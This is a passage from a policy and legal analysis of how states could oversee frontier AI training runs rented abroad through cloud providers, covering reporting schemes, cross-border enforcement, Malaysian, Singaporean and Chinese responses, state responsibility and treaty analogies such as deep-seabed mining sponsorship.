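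Someone also has to combine the reports from different providers. FinCEN can do this for American banks because they all report to it, and banks may share information with one another about suspected money laundering. Cloud companies would worry that sharing customer data could break competition law, so Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on what they may share. A government could also copy the rule on cash and make it an offence to split a training run to avoid a report. None of these measures would catch a developer that used one provider in Malaysia and another in Australia, unless the two governments compared their records.

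### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Cloud customers store medical records, private messages and company accounts on rented machines, and people reasonably object to their provider inspecting that data. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme doesn't require sacrificing privacy, because providers already have the usage data. Providers do have records of chip-hours, but many don't now collect passports or ownership records, and passing billing data to a government is a new use of it. In 2021 commenters asked the Commerce Department to respect the EU's data protection law, and the department answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption, though a European court might disagree.

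The privacy objection is stronger against the 2024 proposal than against a scheme limited to frontier training, because the proposal covered every foreign customer. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the relevant workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the customers are companies. A threshold at that level would exclude nearly all individuals, though a lower one meant to catch training runs split into smaller pieces would include more universities and small firms.

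Thresholds also resolve much of the objection about cost. Most of the commenters in 2021 expected the checks to be a burden, and some predicted that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Others thought the effort would be wasted because skilled hackers can evade identity checks. Hackers need only a few servers and can switch accounts, but a frontier developer needs thousands of chips for weeks, which makes evasion much harder. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a provider can afford to check a customer that spends that much. Losing customers abroad is a more serious risk. If only American providers had to report, a developer that valued secrecy could rent from a foreign one.

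Trade secrets are a harder problem, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also compete with them. With a system that recognised training runs, they would learn when a rival had started a new model and roughly how large it was. They can already guess some of this from the bill, and a law could limit their use of the data to the required report. A Chinese or French developer would probably worry more about Washington learning of its plans. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments.

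In its response to the 2024 proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the cloud industry trade group i2Coalition argued that providers should be able to rely on a customer's certification about its AI model when deciding whether to report. This would cost little and protect trade secrets, but a developer that meant to break a limit would probably sign a false certificate too. A certificate would be more useful if the provider had to compare it with the customer's chip-hours. For example, a provider would have reason to question a customer that declared a run of 10^24 FLOP but used 30 million B200 hours, which is far more than such a run needs.

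## Can a home state enforce its rules on computers in another country?

Suppose a cloud provider's records show that a firm from state A is training a model above state A's limit in a Malaysian data centre. State A can order the firm to stop and can punish the firm and its managers at home, but it can't send inspectors to the data centre unless Malaysia agrees. Without Malaysia's help, state A can therefore punish a forbidden run much more easily than it can find or stop one.

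### What a home state can do on its own territory

State A can act fastest by ordering the parent company to shut the run down and fining it for every day the run continues. Engineers usually control a large run over the internet, so staff in state A can stop it without anyone entering the building in Malaysia. International law allows such an order because state A is only compelling people on its own territory.

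If the managers refuse, state A can fine the company, withdraw licences it needs, prosecute the directors who approved the run and seize property in state A. It can also stop suspects from leaving, as China did with two co-founders of Manus. The effect of these measures depends on how many people and assets the firm has at home. ByteDance has thousands of staff in China, whereas a start-up that had moved its founders and money to Singapore could ignore most of these penalties.

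State A could also try to take away what the firm gained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A government could similarly order a firm to delete the weights of a forbidden model, even if the only copy were abroad, but it would have no reliable way to confirm that nobody had kept another copy.

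### Records held abroad

A state can also order a company on its territory to hand over records kept in another country. In the 1980s an American grand jury wanted documents from the Caribbean branches of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami. Local secrecy laws restricted their disclosure, but a US court fined the bank $25,000 a day until it produced the documents, for a total of more than $1.8 million.

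American law was less clear about cloud companies. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data in Ireland. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Act requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

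The CLOUD Act amended a law that covers companies offering the public "computer storage or processing services", so it fits rented computing power fairly well. American prosecutors could probably demand Oracle's records of ByteDance's computing use in Johor. But they would need to be investigating a crime, and exceeding a FLOP limit is not a crime in the United States. The Act gives them little power over Aolani or Indosat unless those companies do enough business in America for a US court to have jurisdiction over them.

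A foreign law may forbid a provider from disclosing data. The CLOUD Act allows agreements in which each government lifts such restrictions, and the United States has signed them with Britain and Australia. Without an agreement, a provider that receives an order can ask an American court to weigh the foreign law, but the court may still enforce the order.

### What needs the host's help

The ban on searches and arrests in another country without its consent probably also covers remote searches of servers there, though states disagree. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job interviews, recorded their passwords and used them to download files from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service later opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents.

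A state usually requests evidence from abroad under a mutual legal assistance treaty. State A's justice ministry writes to its counterpart in state C, whose police or courts then collect the evidence under their own law. State C can refuse if it thinks the request would harm its security, and many treaties let it refuse a search if the conduct is not a crime there. The process is also slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests from other countries. A cluster of 15,000 B200 chips can perform 10^26 FLOP in about 98 days, so the evidence could easily arrive after the developer had copied the weights home.

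If the people who ran the training are in state C, state A has to request their extradition. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both states, a rule called double criminality. Under this rule, a host state with no limit on training would have to refuse if the only charge were training too large a model.

Prosecutors can sometimes choose a charge that is a crime in both countries. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that her conduct was not a crime in Canada, because Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the accusation was essentially fraud, which is a crime in both countries. State A could likewise charge an engineer with lying to the cloud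 provider about who was paying for the chips, if the engineer had done so.

The Meng case also shows that a host country can suffer for helping. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them in September 2021, when she went home under an agreement with American prosecutors. Malaysia would presumably consider this before arresting a Chinese engineer at Washington's request.

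### Swarm Technologies

In 2018 Swarm Technologies, a California start-up, had four satellites launched abroad without the approval it needed from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio communication in the United States. The company planned to connect devices through very small satellites, and these "SpaceBees" were a quarter of the size of a standard small satellite, according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. The FCC had turned down Swarm's application because it thought the American tracking network might not routinely detect anything so small (Gizmodo), and operators can't steer around an object they can't see.

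Swarm launched the satellites anyway in January 2018, from an island off the Indian coast on an Indian government rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition* (2018). Fortune (2018) described Swarm as the first company to launch satellites without any government regulator's permission.

The FCC learned of the launch only in March, after it had granted Swarm a different approval, which it then set aside (In Compliance Magazine). Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC found out. Investigators found that the company had also exchanged signals with the satellites for more than a week from ground stations in the state of Georgia (TelecomLead, *Swarm to pay $900,000 fine for launching satellites*). In December 2018, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan and report to the FCC before its launches for three years.

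The FCC fined Swarm only after the launch, because it did not know about the launch and had no authority over the rocket or the launch site. India's space agency apparently did not check that the FCC had approved the satellites before launching them. The FCC did have authority over Swarm, its ground stations and its future licences. Those licences were probably worth more to Swarm than the amount of the fine, because it could not run its business in the United States without them.

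Swarm recovered quickly. Three redesigned satellites reached orbit with the FCC's approval the same month as the settlement, according to GeekWire, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

A similar fine would matter even less to an AI developer. Training to 10^26 FLOP on 15,000 B200s takes about 35 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $100 million, so a $900,000 fine would add less than 1%. A legislature can set much higher fines, and Swarm's settlement may well have deterred other satellite companies. But no fine can bring a satellite back or remove a model that the developer has already copied. A developer might also bet that its government would be reluctant to punish it once the army wanted to use the model.

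To prevent the launch, somebody at the launch site would have had to ask Swarm for its licence. In AI training, the cloud provider is in that position. A host state could require its providers to see proof of the home state's permission before starting a very large training run, but this works only if the host state wants to help.

### What Malaysia wants

Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of the investments Malaysia's government approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

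Malaysia's rules mostly concern chips that leave the country. Importing AI chips requires no licence, but since July 2025 the government has required a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of Malaysia. It introduced the permit after allegations that companies were smuggling chips through Malaysia to China. The permit rule doesn't affect a Chinese developer that rents chips that stay in Malaysia, and Malaysian law doesn't require data centre operators to disclose who their users are.

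When the remote access rule came out in November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply if they wanted to buy American goods. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he said, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The government also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies on Washington's trade blacklist (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). This goes further than the American rule could require, because an instruction from Kuala Lumpur has force inside Malaysian data centres.

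The Malaysian government may not be able to do much more now. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." If state A had asked Malaysia in November to find a particular training run, the ministry would first have had to look for the chips.

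Malaysia plans to collect more information. Johari wants to legally require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, counting only chips that fall under American export controls (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*). A separate data centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027. Chip counts and electricity use would help an investigator find a large cluster but not identify its tenant. Many operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, and those that only provide the building may not know who uses the machines.

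Much of Malaysia's caution is economic. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the American rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. A limit on all large training runs might cost Malaysia more, because it would also affect American cloud companies' projects.

### What Singapore wants

A minister told Singapore's Parliament in February 2025 that the country had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account (CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*). Singapore's own law on strategic goods follows export control regimes that many countries have agreed on, so it would probably find it easier to enforce a training limit set by treaty than one set by a single government.

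Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated the position after the November rule and added that Singapore could help American officials carry out checks there. He said the government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore used their advanced chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Tracking chips is easier for Singapore than for Malaysia, because few of the chips that Nvidia bills to Singapore arrive there. In 2025 the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1% of its chips.

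Singapore's government wants "trusted access" to American technology for legitimate companies, and on 17 November it agreed with BIS to work on practical arrangements (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). It can help in return, since it is willing to act against businesses that use Singapore to get round other countries' controls.

Singapore has also had trouble getting US help with its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Its police and customs began the investigation in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’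 for legitimate businesses*. If friendly governments struggle to exchange evidence about the same company, rivals will find it much harder.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS checks foreign buyers mainly through post-shipment verifications, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are at the location given in the paperwork. These visits require the host government's consent. Since 2022, BIS has been able to put pressure on governments that withhold it. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify, and after another 60 days it can start moving the company to the Entity List.

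BIS has few people to make the visits. According to a 2023 study of chip smuggling, a single BIS officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS may have added staff since then, but Malaysia alone now has 117 approved data centre projects.

The best-documented recent check took place at Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore's government had been investigating the company since February but learned only around the time of the check that BIS was interested in it too (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). The United States blacklisted several companies affiliated with Megaspeed in November 2026, about 17 months after the check. Several frontier training runs could start and finish in that time, though the pace may be normal for an export control investigation.

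Such a visit would also reveal little about training. An inspector can count the servers and check their serial numbers against the export papers, but can't tell from the hardware who is using it. To find out who is training what, BIS needs the data centre's customer records, and the remote access rule leaves it to chip sellers to ask about those.

### Laws against obeying foreign laws

Some governments forbid their companies to comply with another state's rules. Britain used such a law against the American pipeline embargo in 1982. The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018, when the United States brought back its sanctions on Iran. European companies may not comply with the listed American laws without the European Commission's permission, and they can sue to recover losses those laws cause them.

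The statute has not kept European companies in Iran. Total, the French oil company, gave up a large gas project there in 2018 because it could not risk losing its business with American banks and investors. In a 2021 case about a German telephone company that had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts, the EU's highest court ruled that if the evidence suggests a company cancelled to obey American law, the company has to prove otherwise. This strengthened the statute, but the court also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. Firms with large American businesses might therefore be able to justify cancelling.

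The EU's blocking statute does not list the American export rules on chips, so a data centre in France can turn away Chinese customers to comply with those rules without breaking the statute.

China's version, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (January 2021), covers foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country. A Chinese company that runs into such a law must report it within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the law, and Chinese companies can sue anyone who complies and causes them losses. ByteDance's situation fits these rules quite closely, since an American rule now obstructs business between it and a Malaysian company.

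China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets the government put on a list anyone who helps make or carry out discriminatory foreign measures against the country, and take action against their spouses and close relatives too.

The ministry had the power to forbid compliance for five years before first using it. On 2 May 2026, it ordered companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners accused of buying Iranian oil (Yilmaz 2026, *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms*).

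### China's additions in 2026

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued much broader regulations. Under Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the justice ministry decides whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by asking whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct. Once the ministry finds a measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so, although Chinese companies can apply for an exemption. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* reports that foreign companies that take part can have their assets frozen and lose the right to trade with China. Anyone whose violation amounts to a crime can be prosecuted.

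The justice ministry has used the regulations twice, both times against investigators who wanted evidence. In May it acted against the EU's inquiry into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and in August against the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. In the JD.com case, the ministry barred everyone from helping the investigators. A spokesperson said the EU had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

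China could use the same power against a foreign government that wanted records of a training run. If Alibaba trained a model in Malaysia and kept the logs in Hangzhou, an American or European request for the logs could lead to an order like the one for JD.com. A companion decree restricts anyone from collecting supply-chain information in China in breach of Chinese rules. It could hinder a chip seller's lawyers trying to find out in Shanghai who owns a data centre's customer.

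A Chinese order against the remote access rule might hurt the Chinese companies it was meant to protect. If Beijing punished Malaysian data centres for answering chip sellers' questions about their customers, the data centres would have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips, and without the chips they could not offer the computing power that ByteDance wants to rent.

### Beijing's answer to the remote access rule

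China objected to the rule the day after its announcement. The foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual phrase for American laws that reach companies abroad (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, an accusation close to the test in its own 2021 rules.

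The complaint has some merit, because the United States has only a weak claim to govern what a Chinese company computes in Malaysia. But China makes similar claims. In its April regulations, it claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection to China. In October 2025, China announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese export licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value, although it suspended that rule a month later as part of the trade truce.

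By early December China did not appear to have taken any countermeasure against the remote access rule. It had responded faster to earlier American restrictions. In August it barred six American organisations from doing business with China and stopped US certification agencies from carrying out some factory inspections there, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). This time it has reasons to wait. The trade truce expires in January, Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get a licence.

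China would not necessarily object to foreign enforcement of a limit on training that it had agreed to. The 2021 rules exempt foreign laws that apply abroad under a treaty China has joined, and the April regulations suggest treaties as one way to settle competing claims. If China and the United States both joined a treaty limiting training, a Chinese company could not use the 2021 rules to refuse an inspection that the treaty allowed.

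## When is a state answerable for what its firms do abroad?

If a firm's home state will not stop a forbidden training run in Malaysia, other governments may try to hold the home state responsible. General international law makes this difficult. A state normally answers for a private company only if the company was acting for the state or the state neglected a duty to control it. No treaty yet creates such a duty for AI training, but several older treaties do in other fields, and an international court has explained in detail what the duty requires for deep-sea mining.

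### When a company's act counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission (2001) set out the general rules in 59 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under them, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it, meaning the conduct counts as the state's own, and that breaks one of its international obligations.

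What ministries, armies and courts do always counts as the state's conduct. What private companies do normally doesn't, with three main exceptions:

- **Public authority (Article 5).** The law gives a company a governmental function, such as running a prison, and the company is acting in that role.
- **Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).** The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) cover people "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State".
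- **Adoption (Article 11).** The state acknowledges what private people did and adopts it as its own conduct.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has applied the control test strictly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' crimes against civilians. Responsibility would have required effective control over the operations in which the rebels committed those crimes. The Court confirmed this test in 2007.

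A state can also become responsible for private conduct after that conduct has begun. The Court did not treat the militants' initial attack on the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 as Iran's own act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. After Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided that it should continue, the militants' conduct counted as Iran's.

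According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state is normally not responsible for the acts of a company it owns. The exceptions are when the company uses public powers and when the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result.

### Attribution in the four-state example

Suppose that state A has joined a treaty that limits training, and a firm from state A exceeds the limit in a data centre in state C. If the firm trained the model for its own commercial reasons, the training run is not state A's act. Tax breaks, cheap loans or a national plan to lead the world in AI would probably not change that, since much closer support was not enough in the Nicaragua case.

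The answer would be different if state A's defence ministry had ordered this model and told the firm to train it abroad. Article 8 would then apply, but another government would have to prove the order, and the contract would probably be secret. If the army began using the model only after the firm had trained it, that would probably not amount to adoption, because buying a product is not taking responsibility for how the firm made it.

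Attribution is even less likely for the other three states. State B's cloud company and state D's chip maker are private businesses, and even if state C owns the data centre, it is only renting out the facility. If state A's government carried out the run itself, state C could be responsible under Article 16 for knowingly helping, but only if the same limit also bound state C.

Conduct attributed to a state must also breach one of the state's obligations before the state is responsible for it. As long as no rule limits training, a defence ministry could openly train a model on rented computers abroad, and the training itself would not put the state in breach.

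### Answerable for failing to act

A state can also be responsible for its own neglect. Many obligations require due diligence, which means a state must take reasonable measures to prevent harm or a breach by others but does not guarantee the result. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that damaged land in the American state of Washington. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, but did not find that Albania had laid them.

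The ICJ applied this reasoning to private companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for private companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The Court replied that the question of attributing private conduct to a state "does not arise", because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate. A state may be responsible if it does not take the legislative and regulatory measures necessary to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction.

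Three other parts of the opinion would matter for AI if courts applied the same reasoning to it. The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more a state must do to prevent it. A state can breach this duty before any harm occurs, since harm matters only for compensation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. If a state owes the duty to the whole international community, any other state may demand that it stop the breach, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself.

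Advisory opinions do not bind states, though they carry a lot of weight, and this one concerned the environment. No court appears to have applied the duty to prevent harm to the training of an AI model. The Corfu Channel principle is broader, since it forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A UN group of experts applied a similar idea to computers in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm, and governments still disagree about whether international law makes it binding. It is also unclear which of another state's rights a firm would violate just by training a model.

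### Must a home state regulate its companies abroad?

The ICJ's phrase "under its jurisdiction" clearly covers companies operating on a state's own territory. It might also cover a state's companies elsewhere, because nationality is an accepted ground for jurisdiction, but the Court did not say. Harro van Asselt, a professor of climate law at Cambridge, points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) that the Court did not discuss duties that reach beyond a state's borders, although some participants had raised them.

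Under Principle 2 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, states should make clear that they expect companies domiciled in their territory to respect human rights wherever they operate. According to the official commentary, human rights law does not generally require home states to regulate what those companies do abroad, nor does it generally forbid them to do so if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction.

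A state can usually regulate its firms' conduct abroad on the basis of their nationality, but it has no general duty to do so. This is because human rights treaties mostly oblige a state to protect people on its own territory or under its power, and in 2011 governments had not accepted a general duty to protect people elsewhere from their own countries' companies.

Courts have since disagreed about how far such duties reach. According to *Caution and Silence*, the European Court of Human Rights declined in *Duarte Agostinho* to extend jurisdiction to climate harm abroad, while the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has been more willing to recognise cross-border environmental duties. Three weeks before the ICJ's opinion, the Inter-American Court found that states must make companies check their climate impact along the whole value chain, including emissions in other countries. None of the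 states most involved in training abroad, such as China, the United States and Malaysia, accepts that court's jurisdiction.

In the four-state example, state C has the clearest duty of due diligence, because the computers are on its territory. But the Corfu Channel principle depends on what the state knew, and Malaysia, which does not know who imports Nvidia's chips, could plausibly deny knowing about a particular training run. That defence would weaken over time, especially if the government chose not to find out. The ICJ inferred Albania's knowledge partly from how closely Albania watched the channel.

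State A may have a similar duty if managers direct the run from an office there. If the firm's nationality is the only link, Principle 2 suggests that state A has no general duty to act. State B and state D have even weaker links.

### Treaties that cover nationals abroad

Some treaties require more of home states than general international law does. Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, whether a member must apply its bribery law to its nationals abroad depends on its other criminal laws, but some arms control treaties require members to cover their nationals' conduct abroad without that condition.

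Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit banned activities, including through criminal law, on its territory and in other places under its jurisdiction. Each member must also extend its criminal laws to banned acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A natural person is a human being, so the Convention does not require a member to punish its companies for what they do abroad. In the training example, a clause like this would cover the managers and engineers from state A but not the firm or its subsidiary.

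Article III of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes the same approach. Each member must prohibit "natural persons possessing its nationality from undertaking any such activity anywhere". The treaty dates from 1996 but is still not in force, because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and less precise. Article IV requires each member to take measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". A state could read "jurisdiction" as covering its nationals abroad, but the text leaves this unclear. At later conferences, members have called on one another to apply these measures to their nationals abroad where their constitutions allow it. The Convention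 has no inspectors, so nobody routinely checks whether members do this.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 imposes the heaviest responsibility on states. The Soviet Union wanted to allow only governments in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. As a compromise, Article VI makes states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. Many space lawyers conclude that a state answers for its companies in space as it would for its own agencies, even without proof that it controlled them.

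Article VI does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one. In the Swarm case, the appropriate state could have been either the United States or India. Article VII reduces this difficulty for compensation, because it makes a state liable for damage if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Both the home state and the host state can therefore be liable for damage caused by the same object.

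| Treaty | Whose acts | Where | Result or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Everyone within the state's jurisdiction, plus its citizens | Its territory and places under its control; anywhere for citizens | Must pass criminal laws; effort in enforcing them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Anyone | Its territory, or "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | Probably effort, though "prevent" is a strong word |
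| Test-Ban Treaty, Article III (not in force) | Everyone within the state's jurisdiction, plus its citizens | Its territory and places under its control; anywhere for citizens | Must prohibit the acts; effort after that |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Government agencies and private entities | Outer space | Result, on a common reading, plus authorisation and supervision |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 139 | Companies that the state sponsors | The international seabed | Effort |

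### Deep-sea mining and the duty of a sponsor

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national waters, which it calls "the Area", as the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica and a state to sponsor it.

Sponsorship addresses the problem of companies with links to several countries. A company needs the sponsorship of its state of nationality and, if another state or its nationals effectively control it, of that state too. No state has to sponsor a company, but one that does must issue a certificate accepting responsibility, which avoids later disputes over whose company it is. The Authority has not insisted on a second sponsor for companies with foreign owners, which weakens the rule.

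Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsored the company Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), both states asked the Authority to defer the applications, and in March 2010 Nauru proposed seeking an advisory opinion on how much a sponsoring state might have to pay. The question went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg.

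The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states that sponsor deep-seabed contractors a "responsibility to ensure" that those contractors follow the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (1 February 2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS held unanimously that a sponsoring state does not have to achieve that result in every case. The state is obliged to "exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", which the Chamber called an obligation of due diligence.

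A sponsoring state must pass laws and take administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for making the contractor comply. These measures may include active supervision. The state must keep them in force for as long as the contract lasts, should keep them under review, and must make the contractor's obligations enforceable. Signing a private agreement with the contractor is not enough, because other states could not rely on it and might never see it.

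The sponsoring state must take more care when the activity is riskier. Mining calls for more care than prospecting, and new scientific knowledge can raise the standard. The state must also act before the science is certain if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

Sponsors also have some direct obligations. They must assist the Authority, apply a precautionary approach and best environmental practices, and make sure that people harmed by pollution can claim compensation. A sponsor that fails to meet one of these obligations cannot defend itself by showing that it supervised its contractor well.

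### When a sponsoring state has to pay

The Chamber held that a sponsoring state is liable under the Convention only if it has failed to carry out its own responsibilities and that failure caused damage. The claimant has to prove the causal link. A contractor's acts are not attributable to the sponsor unless the company acts as a state organ or the state adopts its conduct as its own.

Suppose waste from a mining ship ruins a fishery. If the sponsoring state has good laws and inspects the ship, but the contractor has hidden its test results, the state owes nothing. The contractor must pay, and if it goes bankrupt, part of the damage may go uncompensated. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund to cover it.

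A sponsoring state that carried out no inspections is liable for the actual damage if the claimant can show that inspections would have prevented it, unless the contractor has already paid in full. If a contractor has several sponsors, the claimant can demand the whole amount from any of them. A sponsor that neglects its duties without causing damage still breaks international law, but customary law determines the consequences.

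These rules would suit AI training less well in one respect. A mining spill happens near the mine and has an identifiable cause, but a model might cause harm years after training, after someone stole it or used it in ways the developer never intended. A claimant would then struggle to prove that the home state's lax supervision caused the harm. The duty to pass and enforce laws would still be useful, because other states could complain of a breach before anyone was harmed.

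### Sponsors of convenience

The Chamber refused to lower the general standard for developing countries, even though Nauru can't supervise a mining company as Germany can. But it accepted that the precautionary approach could require more of countries with greater scientific and technical capabilities.

The Chamber reasoned that companies from rich countries could otherwise set up subsidiaries in poorer ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". It warned that sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger uniform environmental and safety standards. The phrase recalls flags of convenience, under which shipowners register vessels in countries with lenient rules. An AI developer could also look for a lenient state, and registering a company takes much less work than opening a mine.

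The Chamber's answer covers only members of the Convention. The Canadian firm The Metals Company, which now owns both Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, has since applied to the government of a non-member.

### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The International Seabed Authority has issued exploration contracts but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to speed up reviews of seabed mining in international waters. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company then applied under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a 1980 US law. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention.

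NOAA says that exploring and mining the deep seabed are freedoms of the high seas, which states must exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. Most other governments hold that only the Authority can grant rights to these minerals. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that no other country is known to accept applications for such rights on its own, and that companies had applied for or received American rights to an area of the main Pacific mining zone about half as large as the area the Authority has designated for mining there. Some of the claims overlap with areas that the Authority has already contracted out or reserved for developing countries.

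The Metals Company had no permit to mine in early December 2026. NOAA expected to decide by mid-month on the company's application for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). It had earlier aimed for the end of October. The decision concerns only certification, a finding that the application can move to the next stage. An environmental impact statement and another round of public comments would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, an industry newsletter article, reports that a senior NOAA official has promised a first recovery permit within 12 months.

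NOAA has already certified what appears to be a separate application from the same subsidiary, for exploration. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, saying the agency had not made the relevant documents public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

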